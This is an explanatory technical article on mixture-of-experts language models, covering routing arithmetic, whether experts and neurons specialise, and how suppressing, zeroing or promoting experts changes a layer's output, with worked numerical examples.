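# Experts, routing decisions and neuron groups as units of intervention in mixture-of-experts language models

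## How a mixture-of-experts layer computes and what can be changed in it

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) language model uses only part of its neural network to process each token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Like most language models, it is a transformer, a stack of layers in which attention blocks alternate with feed-forward blocks. Attention blocks move information between tokens, and feed-forward blocks process each token separately. A dense transformer has one large feed-forward network in each layer and runs all of it for every token. An MoE layer instead has many smaller feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token.

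Developers use MoE layers because they add parameters to a model without a proportional increase in the computation for each token. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) describes a model with 47 billion parameters that uses 13 billion of them on each token. *OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024) compares a dense model and an MoE model trained with the same number of active parameters. The MoE model reached the dense model's performance on about a third of the training tokens. *An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2026) lists GLM-5.2 and Kimi-K3 among the frontier models that now use the design.

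Researchers and developers sometimes want to change how a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model behaves without retraining it, for example to make it refuse harmful requests more often. They can do this by steering, which means changing the model's internal computation as it runs. In an MoE model, they can change the router's scores, a whole expert, a single neuron, or a set of neurons from several experts. The layer's arithmetic determines how these options relate to one another.

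### One token through the layer

Each token has a running vector, the residual stream, to which every block adds its output. In the two models described in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), this vector has 2,880 coordinates. Before each MoE block, these models rescale it to a standard size, producing a vector $x$.

The router is usually a single matrix $W_r$ with one row per expert. Multiplying it by $x$ gives one raw score per expert, the router logits $z = W_r x$. A softmax turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

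$$p_e = \frac{\exp(z_e)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

Top-k selection keeps the $k$ experts with the highest scores, and only those run. Each chosen expert computes an output vector $E_e(x)$, the layer multiplies it by a routing weight $g_e$, and the sum goes into the residual stream:

$$y = \sum_{e} g_e\,E_e(x), \qquad g_e = 0 \text{ for every expert not chosen}$$

Models differ in how they compute $g_e$ from $p_e$. OLMoE uses $p_e$ unchanged, so the weights of the chosen experts add up to less than one. Mixtral and gpt-oss apply the softmax to the top $k$ logits alone, so the weights add up to one. According to *Distribution-Consistent Inference for Dynamic Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), Qwen3-30B-A3B renormalises its routing scores, which gives the same weights as a softmax over the top $k$ logits because the common denominator cancels.

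The difference between the two rules affects anyone who edits the logits. In an invented layer with four experts, logits 2, 1, 0 and −1, and $k = 2$, the OLMoE rule gives the two chosen experts weights of 0.64 and 0.24, while the Mixtral rule gives 0.73 and 0.27. If the third expert's logit rises from 0 to 0.9, it is still below the second expert's, and nothing changes under the Mixtral rule. Under the OLMoE rule, both chosen experts lose about a tenth of their weight, falling to 0.57 and 0.21, because the denominator has grown. If the logit rises to 1.1, the third expert replaces the second under either rule, and its output enters the sum in place of the second's. Editing a router logit can therefore change the experts' weights gradually or abruptly change which experts are used. A single general formula hides the difference between the two rules. For example, *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert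 (De)Activation* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) gives one renormalised formula for six MoE families.

### From experts to neurons

Inside an expert the usual design is SwiGLU, a feed-forward network in which one set of signals gates another. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, write it as

$$h = \mathrm{Swish}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\,x), \qquad E(x) = W_{\text{down}}\,h$$

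where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate and $\mathrm{Swish}(s) = s/(1+e^{-s})$ is a smooth curve that stays near zero for strongly negative inputs and rises almost linearly for positive ones. (The gpt-oss models use a variant with clamping and an extra residual connection.) A neuron is one coordinate $h_i$ of the intermediate vector. Its activation depends on row $i$ of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and row $i$ of $W_{\text{up}}$, and it acts on the rest of the model only through column $i$ of $W_{\text{down}}$. That column is the neuron's output direction, $d_i$. The activation can have either sign, so the neuron can push the residual stream along its direction or against it, but never sideways.

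Putting the two levels together gives the layer's output as a double sum, which Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, use to measure how much each neuron contributes:

$$y = \sum_{e} g_e \sum_{i} h_{e,i}\,d_{e,i}$$

The candidate units of intervention are all parts of this expression. A neuron is a single term, $g_e h_{e,i} d_{e,i}$. An expert is the set of terms that share an index $e$, and its routing weight $g_e$ is their common factor. A neuron group is any chosen set of terms, from one or more experts.

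Because the units nest, some interventions are special cases of others. Halving an expert's routing weight while holding the other weights fixed has exactly the same effect as halving the activation of every neuron in that expert. The converse fails: turning down ten neurons in an expert and turning up five others corresponds to no setting of the routing weight. So long as the routing stays fixed, a neuron group can do anything that an expert can do, and more. If experts turn out to be better control points, the reason cannot be that they reach effects that neurons cannot. It has to be that a useful expert is easier to find, or that its effect holds up better. Edits to the router's logits fall outside this comparison when they change the selection, since they bring in terms that would otherwise have been zero. (Lowering a logit, zeroing a routing weight and deleting an expert's output are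 different operations, and the section on suppressing and promoting experts takes them up.)

The effect of editing a neuron also scales with $g_e$. If the router doesn't select the neuron's expert for a token, $g_e$ is zero and the edit does nothing on that token. When $g_e$ is 0.05, the same change in activation moves the output a tenth as far as when $g_e$ is 0.5. If 8 of 128 experts run on each token and the router uses all experts equally, a group of 100 neurons spread evenly over the experts would have an average of about six neurons in the experts that run on a token.

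The double sum is exact for one layer and one token, but this does not imply that effects add across the whole model. A change in layer 10 alters the vector that the router in layer 11 receives, and may change which experts run in that layer and later ones.

### How many units there are

The models that recur in steering experiments differ a good deal in how finely they divide their layers.

| Model | MoE layers | Experts per layer | Experts run per token | Experts in all |
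|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 32 | 8 | 2 | 256 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 16 | 64 | 8 | 1,024 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 128 | 8 | 6,144 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 36 | 128 | 4 | 4,608 |

Each expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B has 768 neurons, so the model has 48 × 128 × 768 = 4,718,592 expert neurons. Each token runs through 384 experts, which contain 294,912 neurons, or one in sixteen. A researcher can switch off each of the 6,144 experts in turn and measure the result. Doing the same for every neuron takes 768 times as many measurements. There are also about 11 trillion pairs of neurons, and far more groups of three or more.

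Experts also vary in size between models. Each expert in Mixtral has 14,336 neurons. Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, the model steered in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026), has 256 experts per layer with 512 neurons each, so switching off one expert removes a twenty-eighth as many neurons as in Mixtral. The number of experts keeps growing, and *Reproducible Evaluation of MoE Expert Caching* (2026) uses the specification of a frontier-scale model with 82,432. A finding about experts in Mixtral may not hold for models with much smaller experts.

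Dividing a layer into more, smaller experts also increases the number of expert combinations available for each token. Mixtral has 28 possible pairs of experts in each layer, while OLMoE has more than four billion possible sets of eight.

### Shared experts and load balancing

Some models add a shared expert, which runs on every token alongside the routed ones. It is meant to hold common knowledge, leaving the routed experts free to specialise. In the double sum, the shared expert is one more block that top-k selection never removes, so it still runs when the router's selection is changed. Gemma 4 26B-A4B and Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B each have one. Qwen3-30B-A3B and OLMoE have none. When Muennighoff and colleagues tested a shared expert for OLMoE, a model with three routed experts and one shared expert per token did slightly worse than one with four routed experts.

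Load balancing is a feature of training. Left alone, a router tends to favour a few experts, which then get all the practice. When Muennighoff and colleagues trained a model without any correction, its first layer initially sent every token to a single expert, later began to use a second, and left the rest almost idle. The usual remedy is an extra penalty in the training objective,

$$L_{\text{balance}} = N \sum_{e=1}^{N} f_e P_e$$

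where $N$ is the number of experts, $f_e$ the fraction of tokens that go to expert $e$, and $P_e$ the router probability that it receives over a batch. The penalty grows when the same experts have both high traffic and high probability.

Load balancing also works against specialisation, since a chemistry expert should be used heavily on chemistry texts and little on others. The strength of this effect depends on the batch over which load is balanced. *Demons in the Detail* (2025) compares balancing within each micro-batch, a small slice of the training data, with balancing over the whole global batch. Under global balancing, an expert can process much of the mathematical text as long as its load evens out across the rest of the batch, and models trained this way developed experts with markedly higher use in particular domains. Qwen3 uses global balancing (Qwen Team, *Qwen3 Technical Report*,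 2025). Two models with the same layer equations can therefore differ in how useful their experts are as control points.

### Why single neurons came under suspicion

Superposition is the main argument against using the neuron, the obvious small unit in dense models, as a unit of intervention: a network can represent more features (distinct properties of the input) than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed this in small artificial networks. One network had to compress five features into two coordinates, $h = Wx$, and then rebuild them as $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$, where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. It kept only the two most important features when all five were always present, but stored extra features along overlapping directions when features were rare. Overlap causes interference, because reading one feature picks up a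 trace of another, but rare features seldom occur together and the ReLU filters out some of the noise.

When a model has more features than neurons, some neurons must respond to several unrelated concepts. Such neurons are called polysemantic, while neurons that respond to only one concept are called monosemantic. Steering a model by changing a polysemantic neuron disturbs every concept that uses it, and the target concept usually also depends on other neurons that the edit does not change. Polysemanticity is not always visible on inspection. In one of the toy networks, many neurons had a large weight for a primary feature and smaller weights for secondary ones, so their strongest activations seemed to reflect a single concept but their weaker ones did not. The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* notes that when GPT-4 was asked to write short descriptions of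 GPT-2's 307,000 neurons, its descriptions captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of them.

That post distinguishes superposition from a simpler case in which features are orthogonal, and so do not interfere, but do not line up with individual neurons. In the simpler case every neuron is polysemantic, but a group of neurons with the right weights isolates a feature perfectly. In superposition the feature directions themselves overlap, so no weighting isolates a feature perfectly, although a group can still reduce the interference.

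Elhage and colleagues expected MoE models to have less superposition, because an expert that runs only occasionally can devote neurons to purposes that arise only occasionally. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested this with toy networks of equal total size, one dense and the others split into 4, 10 or 20 experts. The dense network represented the most features per dimension, and this number fell as the number of experts rose. The result is consistent with the expectation, but the experts had only one to five dimensions each. The paper also uses "monosemantic" to mean low interference and does not require features to line up with neurons, so the result does not establish that single neurons in an MoE model each represent one feature. The next section covers the evidence from full-sized models. *RouterInterp* (2026) argues that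 whole experts may also be mixed, each specialising in a collection of unrelated domains.

### What a good control point must offer

A unit that is hard to interpret may still be useful for controlling the model. Its usefulness depends on whether changing it has a reliable effect with few side effects, whether that effect generalises to new inputs, and whether there is a way to find the unit in advance.

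A change has a reliable effect if it moves the behaviour in the same direction across many prompts, and moves it further than the same change applied to randomly chosen units of the same kind and number (a matched random control). Changing a single neuron can sometimes have a reliable effect. *Leverage Is Not Reach* (2026) notes that pushing along one neuron's output direction can flip a behaviour such as refusal, but that the same operation on another neuron produces degenerate, repetitive text.

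That second outcome is the most extreme side effect. The paper identifies two strengths of intervention, one at which the behaviour flips and one at which the output collapses, and finds usable control only where the flip happens at the lower strength. Milder damage is easier to miss. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) often succeeds in steering dense models into a chosen language by activating language-specific neurons, but barely examines how fluent the resulting text is. A fair test has to measure how much the change harms performance on tasks it was not meant to affect.

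Routing can prevent an intervention on an MoE model from generalising, because a unit identified on one set of prompts acts on new prompts only if the router selects its expert there too. An expert that carries a behaviour in English chat, for example, may not run on the same request in code or in Chinese.

Finding the unit in advance means choosing it by a rule, using data separate from the data used to score it. This matters because there are so many candidates. If a selection test passes one useless candidate in a thousand, it will select about six useless experts and about 4,700 useless neurons in Qwen3-30B-A3B. First-order estimates, which assume that the output responds in proportion to a small change, take little compute but do not remove the problem. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) measured the actual effects of neurons drawn from the 16 with the highest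 predicted effect, and found that these estimates do not reliably pick out neurons that help. There are fewer experts than neurons to choose from, and the router's choices provide a statistic for ranking them.

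## Whether an expert does one kind of work

A whole expert is a useful control point only if it does one kind of work, and early studies disagreed about whether experts do. In OLMoE, some experts run on a much larger share of scientific papers or code than chance would predict, which suggests that experts specialise in subject areas. In Mixtral, Jiang and colleagues found that arXiv papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers used almost the same mix of experts, although indentation in code always went to the same ones. *OpenMoE* (2024) describes a more extreme case, in which the router sends a fragment such as "ed" to the same few experts regardless of the surrounding sentence.

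An expert can seem to specialise in a subject when it actually specialises in particular tokens. One OpenMoE expert received most of the code and mathematics, but the tokens it received most often included the equals sign and the line break, which are common in such text. Later researchers looked for finer kinds of specialisation. Some concluded that an expert performs one narrow task, and others that it handles many unrelated things.

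### Finding a concept in a single neuron

Herbst and colleagues started with the neurons inside each expert. They used k-sparse probing, which measures how many neurons a simple classifier needs in order to detect a concept. (This k is unrelated to the k of top-k selection.) For a concept such as "this token is in the numerator of a LaTeX fraction", they collected 5,000 tokens, half with the concept and half without. They ranked the neurons by the difference in mean activation between the two halves,

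$$a_j = \left|\,\mathbb{E}[h_j \mid \text{concept}] - \mathbb{E}[h_j \mid \text{no concept}]\,\right|$$

and trained a logistic regression on the $k$ highest-ranked neurons alone, with $k$ running from 1 to 64. If one neuron is enough, the concept is concentrated in that neuron. If accuracy rises only as $k$ grows, the concept is spread over many.

The test covered six dense and six MoE models and 58 concepts, which were parts of speech, LaTeX structures, programming constructs and simple properties of text such as capital letters. Herbst and colleagues scored each probe by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of positive answers that are right) and recall (the share of positive cases that the probe finds). The MoE models scored higher in all four categories. The gap was widest at $k=1$, where MoE experts often came close to a perfect score and dense models scored poorly. OLMoE beat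 the dense OLMo-7B, which uses about seven times as many parameters on each token.

Models with sparser routing had cleaner neurons. Mixtral, which runs a quarter of its experts on each token, scored noticeably lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs a sixteenth. These models differ in many other ways, but Chaudhari and colleagues found the same trend in toy networks.

However, the procedure gives the MoE models some advantages. Herbst and colleagues trained one probe per layer in a dense model but one per expert in an MoE model, then reported the best probe for each concept. The best probe was therefore chosen from 6,144 in Qwen3-30B-A3B but from only 36 in the dense Qwen3-4B. Each MoE probe also used only the tokens that the router had sent to its expert, so the tokens were already partly sorted. This can leave the positive and negative examples unbalanced. If 90% of the tokens that reach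 an expert have the concept, a probe that always predicts the concept gets an F1 of 0.95.

Among the tokens that reach the right expert, one neuron is often enough to detect the concept, so the result is best read as a finding about the router and the expert together. It is still relevant to steering, because an edit to a neuron acts only on those tokens. But the test does not show what else the neuron responds to, and it provides little evidence about the whole expert, which has hundreds or thousands of neurons. Even if each neuron responded to a single concept, those concepts could be unrelated. Herbst and colleagues expect them to be related because the router gives each expert a restricted family of tokens.

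### Labelling whole experts

To check whether experts are coherent, Herbst and colleagues had a language model describe each expert from examples of text on which it was strongly active. They measured activity by the length of the vector that the expert adds to the residual stream, $g_e \lVert E_e(x) \rVert$, because an expert chosen by the router may still output a vector close to zero. They cut two million tokens of varied text into 32-token passages and, for each expert, kept the 40 passages where this vector length peaked highest.

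Gemini 3 Flash Preview read 20 of these passages, together with the words that the expert's output made more likely, and wrote a one-sentence label. In a second prompt, the same model received the label, ten of the remaining passages and ten passages on which other experts in the layer had been active, and picked the ones that fitted the label. Herbst and colleagues did this for every expert in eight layers of OLMoE, three of Qwen3-30B-A3B and three of ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B. Most labels had an F1 above 0.8, and labels for Qwen3 often exceeded 0.9.

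Many of the labels describe narrow tasks. One expert in the last layer of OLMoE closes brackets in LaTeX formulas, and its label got a perfect score. Another completes role-playing game terminology, for example by promoting "damage" or "dungeon". An expert in Qwen3 responds to the names of Iranian provinces, counties and districts. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts perform fine-grained tasks rather than specializing in broad subjects or processing particular tokens.

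A label can score well and still be wrong. An OLMoE expert labelled as responding to names from non-Western cultures scored 0.88, but Herbst and colleagues found on closer examination that it responds to letter sequences common in those names, such as "iy" and "az", and also to "GuruFocus", the name of a website. A low score can show that a label is too narrow. Another expert was labelled as completing common abbreviations because 11 of the 20 passages contained "i.e.", but it also completes "jungle", "Answers", file paths and web addresses. The label covered only 30% of the positive examples, and its F1 was 0.46.

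Herbst and colleagues then used a trigger-target test to check whether the labels predict an expert's effect on the next word. Gemini used each expert's label to write new sentences containing a trigger word, on which the expert should run, and a target word, which the expert should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is the second "the" and the target is "room". The test used ten randomly chosen experts from each of three OLMoE layers, with 20 sentences per expert.

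They measured the expert's effect by direct logit attribution. This method takes the vector that the expert adds to the residual stream and calculates how far it points towards the target word in the model's final output layer:

$$A_{e \to t} = \mathrm{LN}_{\text{lin}}\big(g_e E_e(x)\big)^{\top} u_t$$

Here $u_t$ is the output layer's vector for word $t$, and $\mathrm{LN}_{\text{lin}}$ is a linear approximation of the model's final normalisation. In most cases the labelled expert was among the eight largest contributors in its layer. On sentences written for other experts, the router did not choose it in 80% of cases.

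Both figures need to be compared with chance. OLMoE runs eight experts per token, so ranking among the top eight shows little more than that the expert ran. An average expert is idle on 87.5% of tokens, so being idle on 80% of the control sentences does not by itself show selectivity. The evidence for selectivity is the contrast with the matched sentences, where the router consistently chose the labelled expert and that expert's contribution was often the largest.

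Direct logit attribution is also not an intervention, although Herbst and colleagues call this part of their work causal attribution. It measures an expert's contribution during a normal run and counts only the direct path from the expert to the output. It leaves out what later layers do with the expert's output, and cannot show whether those layers would compensate if the expert were removed. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) calls ablation the standard way to verify that a component is necessary. Herbst and colleagues recommend treating the labels as tentative and checking them with ablations.

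### The superposed specialisation hypothesis

Ilya Lasy, Nora Yinuo Cai and Kola Ayonrinde reached a very different conclusion in *RouterInterp*. They argue that text contains far more fine-grained topics and constructions, which they call micro-domains, than a layer has experts, so each expert must handle several. Under the domain specialisation hypothesis, the micro-domains that share an expert are related, as anatomy, diseases and medical procedures are. They favour the superposed specialisation hypothesis, under which an expert's micro-domains are unrelated.

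One argument for this hypothesis extends the idea of interference from neurons to experts. In the toy networks of Chaudhari and colleagues, features interfered only with others that the router sent to the same expert. Lasy and colleagues infer that a router does best to put dissimilar micro-domains in the same expert, because they rarely occur in the same text. Anatomy would interfere with surgery, which often appears in the same text, but not with tax law. However, related micro-domains may need some of the same computation, which makes it efficient to keep them in one expert.

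Their other argument is that balancing load within a small batch, which covers only a few subjects, spreads each subject across all the experts, so each expert handles part of every subject. This argument is weaker for models trained with global balancing, such as Qwen3.

To test the hypothesis, Lasy and colleagues needed to know which features lead the router to choose each expert. They used sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

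$$a = \mathrm{TopK}_s\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{pre}}$$

$\mathrm{TopK}_s$ keeps the $s$ largest entries and sets the others to zero, and training makes $\hat{x}$ as close to $x$ as possible. Each entry $a_f$ is the strength of one feature, and column $f$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that feature's direction. The SAEs for gpt-oss-20b have 131,072 features for a vector of 2,880 coordinates, so features that overlap in the model can each have a separate entry. Researchers find out what a feature represents by reading the passages on which it is most active. Depending on the layer and on $s$, these SAEs fail to reconstruct between 4% and 23% of the variance in the activations.

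Lasy and colleagues linked features to experts through the routing margin,

$$m_e = z_e - \tau_e$$

where $z_e$ is the expert's router logit and $\tau_e$ is the $k$-th highest logit among the other experts. The expert runs when the margin is positive. From the gradient of the margin, they estimated how much each active feature raises it. A feature ranked high for an expert if it raised the margin on tokens where the expert ran and did not do so elsewhere. They assigned each feature to at most one expert.

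They then took the 20 highest-ranked features of each expert, had a language model describe each feature, and sorted all the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. If an expert handled one coherent domain, its 20 features should fall into one cluster. In fact they fell into 11.3 clusters on average in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b, and into 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE. If features were assigned to 50 equal clusters at random, the expected number would be

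$$50\left(1 - \left(\tfrac{49}{50}\right)^{20}\right) \approx 16.6$$

The experts' features are therefore more closely related than a random selection, but far from a single topic.

Neither reference value is exact. A score of 1 is a strict standard for a domain, because an expert for medicine would score above 1 if anatomy and drugs formed separate clusters. The value of 16.6 assumes clusters of equal size. Unequal clusters would lower it, and the experts would then be closer to random than they appear here. The test is good evidence against one narrow topic per expert, but it does not show how loosely an expert's topics are connected.

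Lasy and colleagues also described whole experts. Their method, also called RouterInterp, has a language model write a description of an expert from passages grouped by the expert's 45 highest-ranked features. The expert ran on some of these passages; on the others, the group's feature was active but the router chose different experts. A second language model then uses the description to predict whether the expert ran on each of 100 unseen passages. The expert ran on 15 of them. The table compares the mean F1 of these descriptions with that of descriptions based on other evidence.

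| Evidence behind the description | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE-1B-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens that most often go to the expert | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Passages where the expert's output is largest (the method of Herbst and colleagues) | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Passages where the expert's routing score is highest | 0.42 | – |
| Passages grouped by SAE feature (RouterInterp) | 0.49 | 0.60 |

The feature-based descriptions list things that have little in common. One expert that Lasy and colleagues picked at random as an illustration, in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, responds to words for injuries such as "bruised", to code and legal citations, to the endings of brand names, and to electronic parts such as diodes. Another expert responds to C preprocessor directives and to herbs and spices.

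These lists predict routing better than the alternatives, which supports the hypothesis. A long list has more chances to match, but the lists also had higher precision than the shorter descriptions (0.47, compared with 0.39 for descriptions based on pairs of adjacent tokens). Their F1 was 0.49, however, so much of the routing in gpt-oss-20b remains unexplained.

### Whether the two accounts conflict

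The scores appear to contradict each other. Herbst and colleagues report an F1 above 0.8 for most experts, and Lasy and colleagues report 0.31 for the same labelling method on OLMoE. Part of the difference comes from the share of positive examples in the test. If that share is $p$, a scorer that always answers yes gets

$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

A scorer that labels every passage positive would get an F1 score of 0.67 in Herbst and colleagues' test, where half of the passages are positive, and 0.26 in RouterInterp, where 15% are. Lasy and colleagues also told their scorer to be stricter, and they point out that the two sets of scores are not comparable.

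The choice of positive examples matters more. Herbst and colleagues drew theirs from the 40 passages, out of 62,500, on which the expert's output was largest. An OLMoE expert runs on one token in eight on average, or about 250,000 tokens of that sample. A label can fit the top 40 passages without describing most of the others. The top examples for a polysemantic neuron can mislead in the same way. Lasy and colleagues tested labels made by Herbst and colleagues' method against everything the router sends to an expert, and 19% of the OLMoE labels were so narrow that they scored zero.

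An expert can therefore produce its largest output on one task and still run on many unrelated tokens. Herbst and colleagues' measurements include examples. They grouped the model's vocabulary into clusters and compared each expert with the average of its layer, once for the tokens it receives and once for the tokens it promotes, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). With 5,000 clusters, the bracket-closing expert scored 0.07 for tokens received and 0.35 for tokens promoted, and the expert for role-playing games scored 0.10 and 0.42. Both receive a nearly average mix of tokens but have a much more specialised effect on the output.

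They also found that experts in late layers deviate far more from the average with 5,000 clusters than with ten, and took this as evidence that experts specialize in narrow tasks rather than broad domains. This inference is weaker, because dividing a vocabulary into more clusters tends to raise this kind of score for any expert.

The open question is what experts do on the many tokens where their output is neither negligible nor close to its maximum. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, come closest to an answer. They trained SAEs on the output of the MoE layer instead of its input. Because that output is a weighted sum over experts, the strength of an active feature splits exactly into one part per expert and a constant:

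$$a_f = \sum_e g_e\, w_f \cdot E_e(x) + b_f$$

Here $w_f$ is the row of the SAE's encoder that detects feature $f$. Zhuo and colleagues averaged each expert's share over 1.5 billion tokens in three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B.

Experts' contributions to features were much more concentrated than their routing weights. In layer 30, the expert with the highest routing weight on a token receives 23% of the total weight on average. The expert that contributes most to an active feature supplies 51% of the positive contributions to it. Zhuo and colleagues count an expert as dominating a feature if its average share is at least 20%. In each of the three layers, between 85% and 93% of the features had one or two dominant experts. Different experts dominated almost entirely different features, and between 38% and 41% of all pairs of experts in a layer had no dominated features in common.

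An expert's features can be separate from those of other experts and still be unrelated to each other. For example, one expert could dominate features for both Java and spices without sharing either with other experts. Zhuo and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.5 interpret up to 2,000 of each expert's features in layer 30. Most experts concentrated on a few themes. One dominated features for Java and Android, another dominated those for web pages, and a third dominated those for geography and weather. This fits domain specialisation better than an arbitrary collection of features. However, part of the evidence is word clouds of the feature descriptions, which emphasise the most common themes and make the others easy to overlook.

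The contrast with RouterInterp may come from the models. Qwen3 has four times as many experts per layer as gpt-oss-20b, and its developers balanced load globally. Both should make experts more coherent. The contrast may also come from the difference between what leads the router to choose an expert and what that expert then contributes. Running the cluster test on the features that each Qwen3 expert dominates would help separate these explanations.

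Some evidence comes from another model, Gemma 4 26B-A4B. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) traces which components influenced the model's output on 23 prompts. In each layer, one or two experts accounted for most of the routed experts' influence, and in many layers the important neurons of the most influential expert had similar themes. The paper calls this a preliminary observation from a handful of cases inspected by hand, and says a single expert should still be expected to mix several features.

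Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, accept that an individual expert does more than one kind of work but argue that a sequence of experts does only one. They recorded each token's top-ranked expert in layers 8 to 16 of gpt-oss-20b and grouped the tokens that followed the same path. The tokens in a group had related meanings, even across languages. One group contained "overseas" and two Chinese words with the same meaning, and another contained words for nutritional substances in three languages. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a colon followed different paths depending on whether it introduced a clause, separated hours from minutes or marked a type in Python code.

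Some of this coherence is expected. With 32 experts in each of nine layers, there are about 35 trillion possible paths, and tokens that share a path match on nine separate classifications, so they are bound to have something in common. To address this, Ye and colleagues split each hidden state into the part the router can read and the part it cannot, then clustered tokens by each part across the same layers. Both kinds of cluster were interpretable, but clusters based on the part the router cannot read were almost entirely repetitions of one token, with 1.1 different tokens in every ten, compared with 4.3 for clusters based on the readable part. Routing therefore does seem to group different words by function, though a single expert reflects only one layer's share of that grouping.

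### What this implies for switching off an expert

A developer might switch off an expert to change one behaviour. If the expert has one main task, most of the damage should be related to that task, and the developer can use the expert's label to decide where to look for it. For example, removing OLMoE's bracket-closing expert should mainly harm LaTeX. That expert also runs on many other tokens, but removing it may do little damage there, because an expert can run on a token and add almost nothing to a given feature. In Zhuo and colleagues' data for layer 30, the lowest of the eight routing weights on a token averages 7.4% of the total, while the smallest of the eight contributions to an active feature averages only 0.5%.

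If specialisation is superposed, the damage is harder to foresee. A developer who removed the gpt-oss-20b expert described above to change how the model writes about injuries might also make it worse at describing circuits. If the interference argument is right, the micro-domains that share an expert seldom occur together, so the side effects would be rare in the prompts used to find the expert and in tests on neighbouring subjects such as medicine. To find them, the developer would need a broad sample of text or a list of the expert's other features to test.

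Successful interventions on experts do not distinguish between these possibilities. Do, Le and Tran (2026), in *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?*, ranked experts by how often they run on mathematics questions and how strongly they favour the most important tokens in those questions. They then tripled the router's score for the top-ranked expert. Accuracy on a sample of mathematics questions rose by 3% to 45% in all ten models tested, and the paper takes this as evidence for domain-specific experts. It compared the results with those of the unmodified models, so it does not show whether raising a random expert's score would also have helped. Lasy and colleagues make the more general point that such results, including those in which removing a few experts switches a model's refusals on or off, show that an expert takes part in a behaviour but not that it does nothing else.

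Even a coherent expert is a large unit. In layer 30 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, 62% of the roughly one million features have exactly one dominant expert, or about 5,000 features on average for each of the 128 experts. A developer who removes the Java expert to change how the model handles one Java construct also removes the main source of thousands of other features. Other experts may also contain neurons that serve the same domain, and the removal leaves those in place.

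## Suppressing and promoting experts through the router

"Removing an expert" can mean several operations with different effects. Lowering an expert's router score enough before top-k selection sends the token to another expert. Setting the expert's output to zero after selection removes its contribution without bringing in a replacement. Promoting an expert can also mean different operations. Raising its score before selection can bring it into the top k and push another expert out, while scaling its routing weight after selection only changes how much its output contributes.

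### One layer under different operations

Take an invented layer with four experts and $k = 2$ that applies the softmax to the chosen logits alone, as Mixtral does. The router logits are 2, 1, 0.5 and −1. To keep the arithmetic short, each expert outputs a single number instead of a vector: 3, −1, 2 and 0. The router picks experts 1 and 2, and the layer's output is

$$0.73 \times 3 + 0.27 \times (-1) = 1.92$$

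Suppose also that expert 1 has two neurons, which contribute 2.5 and 0.5 to its output of 3. The table shows the result of each operation.

| Operation | Experts that run, with weights | Layer output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 (0.73), 2 (0.27) | 1.92 |
| Give expert 1 a very large negative logit | 2 (0.62), 3 (0.38) | 0.13 |
| Subtract 1 from expert 1's logit | 1 (0.50), 2 (0.50) | 1.00 |
| Halve expert 1's final routing weight | 1 (0.37), 2 (0.27) | 0.83 |
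| Set expert 1's output to zero | 1 (0.73), 2 (0.27) | −0.27 |
| Set expert 1's first neuron to zero | 1 (0.73), 2 (0.27) | 0.10 |
| Force expert 3 just above the highest score | 3 (0.50), 1 (0.50) | 2.50 |
| Add 8 to expert 3's logit | 3 (0.998), 1 (0.002) | 2.00 |

The second row shows the strictest form of gating suppression, often called a hard mask. The output falls from 1.92 to 0.13 because of three changes. Losing expert 1's own contribution lowers it by about 2.2. The other two changes come from other experts, as the increase in expert 2's weight lowers the output by another 0.35 and the addition of expert 3 raises it by about 0.75.

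Zeroing an expert's output removes its contribution without bringing in a substitute, so it is the better test of what the expert contributes on a token. Suppression shows how the layer behaves when the expert is unavailable, which also depends on the substitute. If the substitute does similar work, suppression may have little effect even though the original expert was contributing a lot. However, zeroing leaves the layer's sum missing a term, which does not happen in normal operation, and later layers may respond badly to the unfamiliar result.

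Researchers implement these operations in different ways. *How to Loop MoE* (2026) sets the routing probabilities of masked experts to zero before top-k selection and renormalises the rest, which is equivalent to a hard mask. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) sets two of an expert's weight matrices to zero, so the expert outputs zero even when the router selects it. Doing this to one expert lowered the probability of "brain" as the next word after "The patient was diagnosed with a serious" from 15.6% to 3.9%.

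The order of the steps also matters. If a program zeroes expert 1's routing weight after selection and only then renormalises, expert 2 receives all the weight and the layer outputs −1 instead of −0.27.

### Why a small penalty can cause a jump

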